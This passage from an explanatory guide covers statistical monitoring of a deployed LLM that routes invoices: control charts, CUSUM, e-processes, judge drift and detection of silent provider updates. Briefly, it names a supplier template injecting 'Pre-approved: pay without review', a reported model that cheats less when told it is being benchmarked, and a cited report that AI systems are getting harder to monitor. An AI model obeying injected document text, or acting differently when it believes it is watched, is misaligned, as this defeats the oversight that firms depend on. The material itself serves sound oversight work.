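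If the invoice firm used such a monitor and its provider replaced the model overnight, the firm could get nearly 1,500 false alarms a day. It would have to collect new runs, confirm that they were sound and reset the thresholds. An automaton would need less work, because the firm could keep the map and recount the transitions.

New tools can cause similar trouble. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that had learned to use tool names. When they hid all the names, one detector flagged 66% of sound runs, up from 19%. The invoice firm can avoid much of this trouble by labelling activities by purpose. If it replaces its supplier register, calls to the new one should still count as "check supplier" if the new register performs the same check.

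A changed model may also take only familiar paths, but in different proportions. Suppose an update raises the share of invoices sent to a manager from 5% to 15%. Each of those runs follows a route the firm has seen thousands of times, so the firm can notice the change only by counting routes across many runs.

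## Detecting a shift across many runs

Suppose an update raises the share of invoices that the invoice firm's model sends to automatic payment, without a clerk, from 60% to 62%, or from 960 a day to 992. Nobody could pick out the 32 extra invoices, because each takes a route that the firm sees every day.

A large change is easy to see in the totals. If the managers' share of invoices rose from 5% to 15%, they would receive 240 a day instead of 80. A small, lasting change is harder to distinguish from chance. Factories have long used statistical methods to detect such changes on their production lines, and Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that companies should use the same methods to monitor deployed language models.

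### What to count

| Quantity | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Share of cases sent down each route | The model has become more or less willing to pay without a person |
| Share of runs with a missing required check | A new prompt has weakened an instruction |
| Share of each document type | The model is misreading credit notes as invoices, or suppliers are sending different documents |
| Share of outputs that a clerk corrects | Extraction has become better or worse, or clerks are checking less carefully |

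*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also recommends tracking how often an agent uses each tool and how many rounds of reasoning it needs. It advises collecting two to four weeks of these figures as a baseline.

The share of invoices that clerks correct can fall even if the model's extractions have not improved. Clerks see only the 560 invoices a day that the model sends them, so the share will fall if the model starts sending its worst extractions straight to payment. It will also fall if clerks come to trust the model and stop checking.

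### Groups that move in opposite directions

A total can stay the same while the groups inside it change. Suppose the firm splits its invoices by amount:

| Invoices | Number a day | Automatic payments before | Automatic payments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €5,000 | 1,200 | 840 (70%) | 780 (65%) |
| Above €5,000 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 180 (45%) |
| All | 1,600 | 960 (60%) | 960 (60%) |

The model now sends 50% more large invoices to automatic payment, but the overall share of invoices paid automatically is the same. That share can also rise without any change in the model. If the firm receives 1,400 small invoices and 200 large ones one day, and the model treats each group as before, it will send 1,040 of the 1,600 to automatic payment, which raises the share to 65%.

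The firm should therefore split every quantity in the first table by document type, amount and supplier. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows that a pooled figure can hide a decline in one group. Li monitored the quality of an AI assistant's answers on six topics and lowered it on one. When the decline was mild, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even when a strong judge model scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that tested each topic separately detected it with the same amount of judging.

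Shares vary more by chance in small groups, though. Among 100 contracts a day, chance moves a 60% share by about 4.9 percentage points, four times as much as among 1,600 invoices. If a supplier sends only two invoices a week, a shift would take months to detect. It makes sense to follow the largest suppliers separately and put the rest into a few groups.

### Control limits

How far a share moves by chance depends on the number of cases. If each of *n* invoices independently has a probability *p* of going to automatic payment, the standard deviation of the daily share, a measure of its usual spread, is

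√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,600) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. On about two-thirds of ordinary days, the share will be between 58.8% and 61.2%.

The simplest monitor is a control chart, which Walter Shewhart described in a 1931 book on manufacturing. It raises an alarm when a day's figure is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which here means below 56.3% or above 63.7%. If nothing has changed, false alarms occur on 0.27% of days, or once every 370 days on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* shows that the gaps between them vary widely. The firm has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in the first 90 days.

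After a lasting rise to 62%, the daily figure exceeds the upper limit of 63.7% on only about 8% of days. The chart therefore takes about 12 days on average to detect the change, and there is a 7% chance that it won't have done so after 30 days.

### Adding up the days

The chart is slow to detect a shift because it uses only one day's data at a time. CUSUM, the running sum that Dubey used within single runs, also works on daily shares. The firm calculates how many standard deviations each day's share is above 60% and subtracts an allowance as before.

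The allowance should be half the shift the firm wants to catch, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. A rise of two points is about 1.6 standard deviations, so the allowance is 0.8. With a threshold of 4, the first days after the rise might look like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sent to automatic payment | 60.5% | 62.4% | 61.2% | 62.9% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
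| Standard deviations above 60% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Running sum | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The alarm comes on day 6, although no day came near the 63.7% limit. The firm keeps a second sum, of downward deviations, to detect falls as well, as the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes.

| | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
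| Average time to catch a rise to 61% | 70 days | 25 days |
| Average time to catch a rise to 62% | 12 days | 5 or 6 days |
| Average time to catch a rise to 65% | Just over 1 day | About 2 days |
| Average time between false alarms | 370 days | 1,500 days (3,000 if only rises count) |

The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation. R Documentation's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* describes a free function that calculates them for other settings. The statistics company JMP reports a similar advantage in *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, where a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after 10 observations on average, compared with 44 for a three-standard-deviation chart. The simple limit is slightly faster for large jumps, so a firm could reasonably run both.

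All these figures depend on invoices being independent, and Xie warns that a deployed model's interactions usually aren't. Batches of similar invoices can widen the spread from day to day. If the spread were 2 points instead of 1.2, limits at 56.3% and 63.7% would produce a false alarm about every 15 days. The firm should therefore measure the spread from its past daily shares. If it is much larger than the formula gives, something other than chance, such as the day of the week, is affecting the shares.

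### Rare faults

A small sample is enough to estimate a common route's share, but it can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the model skips the supplier check on 0.1% of invoices, or 1.6 a day. By the same formula as for rare branches, a random sample needs about 3,000 invoices to have a 95% chance of including at least one that skipped the check.

If clerks review 2% of the invoices, they look at 32 a day and need 94 days to review 3,000. By then the model will have skipped the check about 150 times. A program that tests every trace against the rule has an 80% chance of finding a skipped check on the first day and a 96% chance by the end of the second.

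A sample with no faults is also weak evidence that the system is working properly. If the clerks find no skipped checks in the 960 invoices they review over 30 days, the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate of skipped checks is below 0.31%, which still allows five a day. The firm has to rely on samples like this one to find faults that no program can recognise, such as a plausible wrong price.

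Control limits also need adjusting for rare events. With an average of 1.6 skipped checks a day, the three-standard-deviation limit is 5.4, so six or more would trigger an alarm. False alarms would occur about once every 166 days, rather than the once every 740 days expected from a normal curve, because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail. For small counts, the firm should calculate the limit from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events occur.

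### Why repeated tests produce false alarms

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the firm runs it once. If the firm runs the test on 30 separate days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Dashboards can raise this chance further by repeating the test after every case.

An e-process is a measure of evidence that the firm may check at any time without losing control of false alarms. It works like a bet. The firm starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the share of automatic payments has risen to 62%. It multiplies the money by 0.62/0.60, or 1.033, for every invoice that goes to automatic payment, and by 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, for every other invoice. If the true share is still 60%, the game is fair, since the average multiplier is

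0.6 × 0.62/0.60 + 0.4 × 0.38/0.40 = 1

The money is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected value never exceeds €1. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches €1/*α* is then at most *α*. If the firm raises the alarm at €20, its chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%, whether it looks once a month or after every invoice. The paper uses this result within single runs to stop agents that are likely to fail.

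A day at exactly 62% multiplies the money by 3.8, so three such days turn €1 into €56. A day at exactly 60%, the ordinary rate, multiplies it by 0.26, so ten such days reduce €1 to about a millionth of a euro. Reaching €20 from there would take 13 days at 62%.

One remedy, used in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), is to place a new €1 bet every day and add up the money from all the bets. If the firm raises the alarm when the total reaches €370, the average wait for a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least 370 days, as with the control chart. With bets aimed at exactly the right shift, this method detects the rise to 62% in four or five days on average.

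Both guarantees depend on an accurate baseline. If the true share was 60.5% all along, the average multiplier is slightly above 1, so the limit on false alarms does not hold.

### Three detectors on the same data

Li compared an e-process with two older methods. All three monitored the gap between a judge model's scores and fixed human scores for the same 200 items. This gap should stay level unless the judge changes, so Li used it to tell a changed judge from a changed product. Each stream had 1,200 positions, and at every fifth position the judge scored one of the 200 items again. In some streams, the judge changed at position 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition and used two kinds of material, an assistant's answers and summaries of online posts.

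The first older method, which Li calls the industry standard, was a rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score. The second was Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. Li set its threshold using 60 additional streams that contained no change.

| Detector | False alarms in unchanged streams | New judge version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Artificial shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
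| Rolling test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% | 97% / 100% |

The first figure in each cell is for the answers and the second for the summaries.

The rolling test raised an alarm in all 60 answer streams and all 60 summary streams that contained a change, but its first alarm came before the change in 16 of the answer streams and 10 of the summary streams. It also raised an alarm in two-thirds or more of the unchanged streams, so an alarm gives the firm very little evidence that a change has occurred.

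The e-process was slow to detect the new judge version, with a median delay of 498 positions for the answers and 555 for the summaries, or about 100 and 110 fresh scores. The rolling test took 130 and 168 positions when it didn't raise an alarm too early. Page–Hinkley was about as slow as the e-process on this change and missed most cases. Like CUSUM, Page–Hinkley depends on an allowance, so a setting aimed at smaller shifts might have narrowed the gap.

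### Learning what to look for

A routing chart can detect changes only in what someone chose to count. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove this limit with a monitor that learns what has changed. At each step, the monitor estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from items after it. It then bets that the classifier will give the next item a higher score than the average for a set of 30 items from before monitoring began.

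If nothing has changed, no guess about the past can make this bet profitable on average, except for a small error that arises because the comparison uses a sample. In simulations, 30 items were enough to keep the time between false alarms at or above its target.

One version of the monitor compares embeddings. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions that might separate old items from new ones, such as "Does the review mention the ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" A combined version averages the two.

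| Stream | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then combined |
| Bird photos | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Combined, then questions |
| Bird photos | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Combined, then questions |
| Clinicians' edits of AI-written notes | A real model update | Combined and embeddings |

Monitors whose target was set in advance were generally slower to detect the change. On the restaurant reviews, even a monitor given a written description of the change was slower. For the yellow bills, such a monitor did about as well as the adaptive one that used only embeddings.

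The clinical notes case most closely resembles work in an accounts department. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI system drafts notes on rheumatology visits and doctors correct them. Its vendor updated the model in February 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. Zhou and colleagues monitored the doctors' corrections from the 60 days before and after the update. In one stream, the share of edits that removed unnecessary or repetitive content fell from 91% to 68%. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes' structure and cut unnecessary information, so the alarm had detected an improvement.

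The changes in the reviews and photos were far larger than a rise from 60% to 62%. The researchers measured false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and photos, but not of clinical notes. They also didn't measure false alarms directly for the monitor that asks questions, relying instead on the fact that it uses the same betting procedure as the others. That monitor cost a median of $13.59 for a stream of 250 clinical notes. The invoice firm already knows what to count for routes and required checks, but it could try this monitor on the comments clerks write when they correct a case.

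### Many quantities at once

Splitting three routes and a few other rates by type, amount and supplier can easily produce 50 series. If each has a false alarm every 370 days, the firm will get about one a week.

The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Li's product monitor scores five qualities in each of six topics, so it runs 30 tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, it raises an alarm when any bet reaches 300 times its starting value, instead of the 10 times that a single test would require.

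This correction delays detection much more for some methods than for others. To return to one false alarm every 370 days across 50 series, the firm would have to widen its control limits from three standard deviations to about four. The chart would then take about four months to catch the rise to 62%. A CUSUM with a threshold of about 5.6 has the same false-alarm rate and still catches the rise in about seven days.

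The correction is stricter than necessary because many of the series depend on one another. An invoice that doesn't go to automatic payment must go to a clerk or a manager, so a change in one share changes at least one other. The firm can also reduce the number of tests. It probably needs a separate alarm for automatic payments above €5,000, but can track the clerks' share of small credit notes in a monthly report.

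### Month-end and other seasons

Suppose many suppliers send their largest invoices on the last three working days of the month, and the share of automatic payments drops to 55%. That is four standard deviations below the baseline, so the chart will raise a false alarm nearly every month.

If larger amounts are the only cause, splitting the invoices by amount solves the problem, since the share within each group stays the same. Otherwise the firm has to compare month-end days with earlier month-ends, and Mondays with earlier Mondays.

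That takes more history than the two to four weeks AWS recommends, which usually include no more than one month-end and so can't show how much month-ends differ from one another. The firm's older records show how the types and amounts of documents varied before it installed the model, but not how the model responds to a busy month-end. Until the firm has been through several month-ends with the model, it should use wider limits on those days and have someone look at the figures.

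### When the right answer arrives late

Route shares are available the same evening, but the firm may learn that a payment was wrong only when a supplier complains or an auditor finds the error. If audit results arrive 30 days after payment and a CUSUM on the error rate needs six days of data to detect a shift, it will raise an alarm about 36 days after the shift.

Error rates are still worth tracking, because many changes in the other figures are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that a monitor should ignore changes that don't noticeably increase errors. Their method works when only some of the correct answers become known, or when they arrive late and in batches.

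A second model can stretch a small number of human checks. Suppose a judge model reviews all 1,600 invoices and finds errors in 3%. Clerks check a random 100 of them and find errors in 4, while the judge found errors in only 2 of those 100. The corrected estimate is

3% + (4% − 2%) = 5%

This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the human sample corrects the judge's bias. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a limit on false alarms that holds however often the firm checks the estimate.

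The test used a small question-answering model. Each step had one question with a human answer and 15 without. From step 200 on, the test included questions that the model was likely to get wrong, and the model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the human answers alone. When GPT-4.1 supplied the extra answers and the method adjusted how much it relied on them, the alarm came at about step 450.

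That is a modest gain. Much of the remaining delay occurs because the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. The firm could restart the average each month, but it would then need to divide its permitted false-alarm rate among the months.

### Baselines that move

Any fixed baseline goes out of date. Once the firm gains suppliers, raises a spending limit or improves a prompt, the old 60% no longer describes normal behaviour. AWS warns that comparing runs with a baseline frozen at launch will eventually produce flags every day. It recommends a rolling baseline, which uses only recent data, with a weekly baseline for agents that are still changing often and a monthly or longer one for stable agents.

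In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) compared fixed and rolling baselines. They simulated five agents that answered questions and learned from one another while some of the correct answers changed. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A rolling baseline of 200 steps avoided most of them. But they also proved that a chart with a rolling baseline can detect a lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. After that, an alarm is no more likely than it was before the shift.

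With a rolling weekly baseline, the invoice firm would have seven days to detect the rise to 62%, and each day the baseline would move closer to the new share. The three-standard-deviation chart has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise in that time. CUSUM has the same problem if it uses this baseline, because its sum stops growing once the baseline reaches the new share.

Slow drift is even harder to detect. If the share rises by 0.1 points a day for 100 days, from 60% to 70%, the average of the previous seven days is never more than 0.4 points behind, which is a third of a standard deviation. The chance of any alarm in those 100 days is about one in three, compared with one in four if the share had stayed the same.

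The firm can keep two baselines. The rolling one adapts to ordinary change and catches sudden jumps. The fixed one comes from a period the firm has audited, and is replaced only after somebody has explained why the figures moved. With a fixed baseline of 60%, the slow rise passes the 63.7% limit after 37 days, though random variation will probably trigger an alarm sooner.

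## Finding out what changed

The CUSUM alarm on day 6 showed that more of the invoice firm's invoices were going to automatic payment, but not why. The firm needs to know the cause before it acts, because restoring last month's prompt won't help if the extra payments come from a faulty supplier register.

### Possible causes

Any of these changes could raise the share from 60% to 62%:

| Cause | How it could raise the share |
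|---|---|
| Different documents | Suppliers send more small invoices, which the model usually pays automatically |
| Edited prompt or rule | Someone shortens the instructions and drops a sentence about when to ask a clerk |
| New model version | The provider replaces the model, and the new one sends fewer cases to clerks |
| Serving fault | A fault on the provider's servers cuts off part of the prompt in some requests |
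| Failing tool | The supplier register returns "active, account matches" for every supplier |
| Instructions in a document | A supplier's new template says "Pre-approved: pay without review", and the model obeys it |
| Changed monitor | A new counting program counts some payments twice |

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, estimates that teams usually detect overloaded or crashed servers within eight hours, because these cause errors and delays, while an unannounced model update can go unnoticed for a day to several weeks. Of 36 publicly documented AI failures in Bajaj's collection, 53% were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The share may be lower for failures in general, because faults that engineers fix within minutes rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

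### Four tests and a decision table

The firm can first compare runs by model version, prompt version and time. CUSUM gives a rough start date for the shift, which is usually just after the last day the running sum was zero. In the firm's figures, the sum was last zero on day 1, so the estimated start is day 2, one day after the actual start. The firm should therefore look for anything that changed within a few days of the estimate.

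A fixed test set is a group of old cases that the firm sends through the live system at intervals. If the firm also stores the tool results for each case and reuses them in the test, changes in the documents or tools can't affect the answer, so a different answer points to a change in the prompt, the model or the servers. The software has to intercept any payment instructions so that the test doesn't pay anyone.

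The firm can also replay recent invoices on the previous model and prompt, using the tool results recorded at the time. If the old version also sends 62% of them to automatic payment, the cause is in the documents or the tool results.

If the alarm came from a judge model's scores, the firm can have the judge rescore some old outputs. Since those outputs are the same as before, a lasting difference in their scores means that the judge has changed.

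| Cause | Fixed test set on the live system | Recent invoices on the previous model and prompt | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different documents | Old answers | 62% | The share hasn't moved within groups of similar invoices |
| Edited prompt or rule | New answers | 60% | Restoring only the old prompt or rule brings back 60% |
| New model version | New answers | 60% | Restoring only the old model brings back 60% |
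| Serving fault | New answers in some runs | 60%, unless the fault affects both versions | Answers to the same case differ by time of day or by server |
| Failing tool | Old answers | 62% | The tool gives wrong results for suppliers whose status the firm knows |
| Instructions in a document | Old answers | Usually 62% | The extra payments come from a few suppliers, and deleting the text restores the old route |
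| Changed monitor | Old answers | 60%, and the current version gives 60% too | The payment system's own log still shows 960 payments a day, or the judge scores old outputs differently |

If the prompt and the model changed in the same week, the firm should replay the invoices on all four combinations of old and new prompt and model. The system might pay more only when the new model runs with the new prompt, and testing each change separately would miss this.

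### Tracing the rise to 62%

The quickest check is to recount the payments. The payment system's log shows 992 automatic payments a day, so the monitor counted correctly. The count did not involve a judge model.

Next, the firm splits the invoices by amount, because a different mix of documents could also produce exactly 992 payments:

| Invoices | Before | If only the documents changed | What the firm finds |
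|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €5,000 | 840 of 1,200 (70%) | 896 of 1,280 (70%) | 840 of 1,200 (70%) |
| Above €5,000 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 96 of 320 (30%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |
| All | 960 of 1,600 (60%) | 992 of 1,600 (62%) | 992 of 1,600 (62%) |

All 32 extra payments are for large invoices, and the mix of amounts is the same as before. The extra payments are spread over many suppliers, so an instruction hidden in one supplier's template is an unlikely cause.

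The firm then runs its fixed test set of 800 old invoices. Last month the live system sent 480 of them to automatic payment, and now it sends 496. The difference of 16 comes from 24 invoices that moved to automatic payment and 8 that moved away from it. If moves in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Because the test uses stored tool results, a change in the supplier register can't have caused the difference.

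The prompt, the model and the servers remain as possible causes. The firm's records show no edits to the prompt or the rules for three weeks. The model's name hasn't changed, but it is an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. The firm replays last week's invoices on the previous dated version, with the same prompt, and gets 60%. The current version gives 62% on the same invoices, and the result is the same at other times of day. The most likely cause is that the provider pointed the alias to a newer version.

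The extra payments may still be correct. The new version may be paying invoices that clerks used to approve without changes, or it may be paying invoices with problems that clerks used to catch. Somebody has to open the 24 invoices that moved to automatic payment to find out.

### How small a change a test set can detect

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the firm would need about 9,300 invoices from before the change and another 9,300 from after it. If it runs the same invoices through both versions, about 780 are enough, assuming 3% of them switch to automatic payment and 1% switch away from it. The firm needs fewer because most invoices keep the same route, so differences between invoices no longer add noise.

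*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) works out how small a change this kind of test can detect. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining power it doesn't need. The study tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of tests had 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. Kaplan treated each question as a single observation because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree.

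Each model answered everything twice so that Kaplan could compare it with itself. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the self-interest questions, the test wrongly found a difference in 2 of 40 such comparisons, as expected at the 5% level. The smallest change it would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error:

| Test | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
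| Self-interest, Qwen reasoning before it answers | About 3 points |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning, or Llama | 6.5–11 points |
| Harmful requests, 35 questions in one wording each | 11–23 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. A better scoring model would help little, because the scoring model accounted for only 2–16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. A firm that asks its model 30 questions each month and finds no change therefore can't rule out a shift of several points.

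Kaplan also trained the models on medical advice that was partly harmful, to see whether the test would detect the effect. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and reasoning was switched off, Qwen's rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was 30 points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to detect. This training is much harsher than a normal update, and larger models may differ. Still, a firm should run its test set with the same reasoning setting as the live system, and repeat the test if anyone shortens the reasoning to save money.

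An unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, although the difference was no longer clear after Kaplan excluded answers that took no position. The invoice firm is looking for a shift of only two points, so it should run the old and new versions at the same time, on the same kind of server if it can.

### What a fixed test set misses

A fixed test set covers only the cases in it. If the firm collected its 800 invoices before any supplier billed in Swiss francs, the test can't reveal that a new version misreads francs as euros. The firm should add a case for every new kind of document and every fault it finds, and report results for the original 800 separately so that they stay comparable across versions.

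A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invites cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of unreleased models, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

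In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more than the others. An accounts department can make its tests harder to recognise by using real old invoices and sending them through the usual channel, without a file name such as "test_014" or a date two years in the past.

### What providers disclose about updates

The firm had to infer the new model version because its records showed only an alias. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers and seven hosting companies tell the public about such changes:

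| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can use to fix the version | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of the version behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one described in its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The nine providers' release notes mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the providers (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in how existing versions behave. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some scores may be debatable.

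The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. A firm that logged only that alias couldn't tell from its logs which model had handled an invoice.

Pinning a version, which means calling it by a fixed name instead of an alias, prevents this. But Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts, safety filters and request routing among the things a provider can still change without touching the model. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two. Pinning also can't prevent server faults, such as those that affected Anthropic's models in 2025.

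Pinned versions also expire, so a firm can replay cases on an old version only while a provider still offers it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon listed it as available for another 143 days.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosting companies in the study, labels each deployed model with a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A customer who records the fingerprint can check months later whether the model has changed. None of the other six companies offered this.

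### Detecting a model change from outside

A customer can also look for undisclosed changes by repeatedly sending the model the same short request. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that these numbers reveal very small changes in a model.

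Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply. The probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The program therefore averages several replies from each period and compares the averages. Suppose the results are:

| Possible first token | Average log-probability before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
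| "Hello" | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| "It" | −1.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| "X" | −2.3 | −2.0 | 0.3 |

The average difference is 0.3. To find out whether chance could explain it, the program mixes the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the difference again. It does this 1,000 times. If only 2 of the splits give a difference of 0.3 or more, the model has probably changed.

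Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They had given some a little extra training, removed some of the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from others, and added random noise to the weights of the rest.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
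| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer written answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a common form of training that makes much smaller changes to a model.

The researchers then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months. An endpoint is an address where a customer's software can reach a particular model. The researchers compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at 7 providers. Thirty-four of the changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, for which users might expect more stability.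 They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

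The invoice firm could run this method every hour for 14 cents a year and save its 800 test invoices for when the method detects a change. An alarm can't show whether the change affects payments, and a day without alarms doesn't rule out a failing tool or an edited prompt.

Many firms can't use a method that relies on log-probabilities, because only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts where the model is almost evenly split between possible replies, so that even a tiny change in the model shifts how often each one appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints at 34 providers.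 *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another monitor that uses only replies, and reports large differences in stability between providers offering the same model.

### A changed system or a changed judge

Suppose the judge model that reviews the firm's invoices used to find errors in 3% of them and now finds errors in 5%. Either the invoice model has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li finds out which by rerunning the judge on the 200 human-scored items. Those items stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change its scores.

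Li's method runs one monitor on the product's scores and another on the items with known answers. If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. If the known-answer monitor also raises one, either earlier or within a set waiting period afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge lowers the product's scores too, so the product monitor may raise an alarm first.

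Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter scoring prompt. The table shows how many of 120 runs the method wrongly blamed on the product:

| Waiting period | Assistant's answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 | 5 |
| 150 items | 18 | 1 |
| 300 items | 10 | 0 |

At 1,600 invoices a day, waiting for 300 more would take less than five hours. Having too few known answers is a bigger problem than this delay. Li tested the method with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, using only 50 known items and scoring one of them at every twentieth position. The method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 98 of 120 runs on the assistant's answers. It never made this error when Li used 200 known items and scored one at every fifth position.

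In half of these runs the product had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. A firm that gets this verdict should therefore repair or replace the judge and then check the product again. The known answers can also go out of date. If the invoice firm raises the payment threshold for manager approval, the recorded routes for some old invoices will be wrong, and a judge that follows the new rule will seem to have drifted.

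Another option is to keep the old outputs and have the current judge score them together with the new ones. Kaplan points out that the judge's biases then cancel out in the comparison, unless the judge can't detect that kind of change.

### Testing an update before adopting it

A firm that pins its model version can test a new one before using it on real invoices. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes writing down what the model must do, grouping the test cases by type of risk, and blocking the update if any group falls short. If the firm checked only the overall score, it could approve a version that scores higher because it reads invoices slightly better, even though it has started paying credit notes.

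One manual test ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict output format often broke when the model changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra fields.

A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests an unannounced change on the servers, but chance explains it at least as well, because they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

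They set their pass marks by intuition and say that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them. The size of each group matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose the invoice firm accepts a new version only if it pays none of 50 old credit notes. A version that wrongly pays 3% of credit notes, or nine a day, would still pass 22% of the time. With 300 old credit notes, it would almost certainly fail. But a version that passes with 300 could still wrongly pay up to 1% of credit notes, or three a day, so the firm also needs the rule that blocks any payment on a credit note.

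After the new version passes, the firm can run it alongside the old one for a few days. Both receive every invoice, but only the old version's instructions reach the payment system. At 1,600 invoices a day, a two-point difference in routing would probably show up on the first day. The comparison also covers any new kinds of document missing from the fixed test set.

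## Reviewing flagged runs and limiting the damage

When a monitor flags an invoice, the firm has to decide whether to release it, correct it or stop it. Clerks' time is limited, so a flagged case should go through the cheapest tests first:

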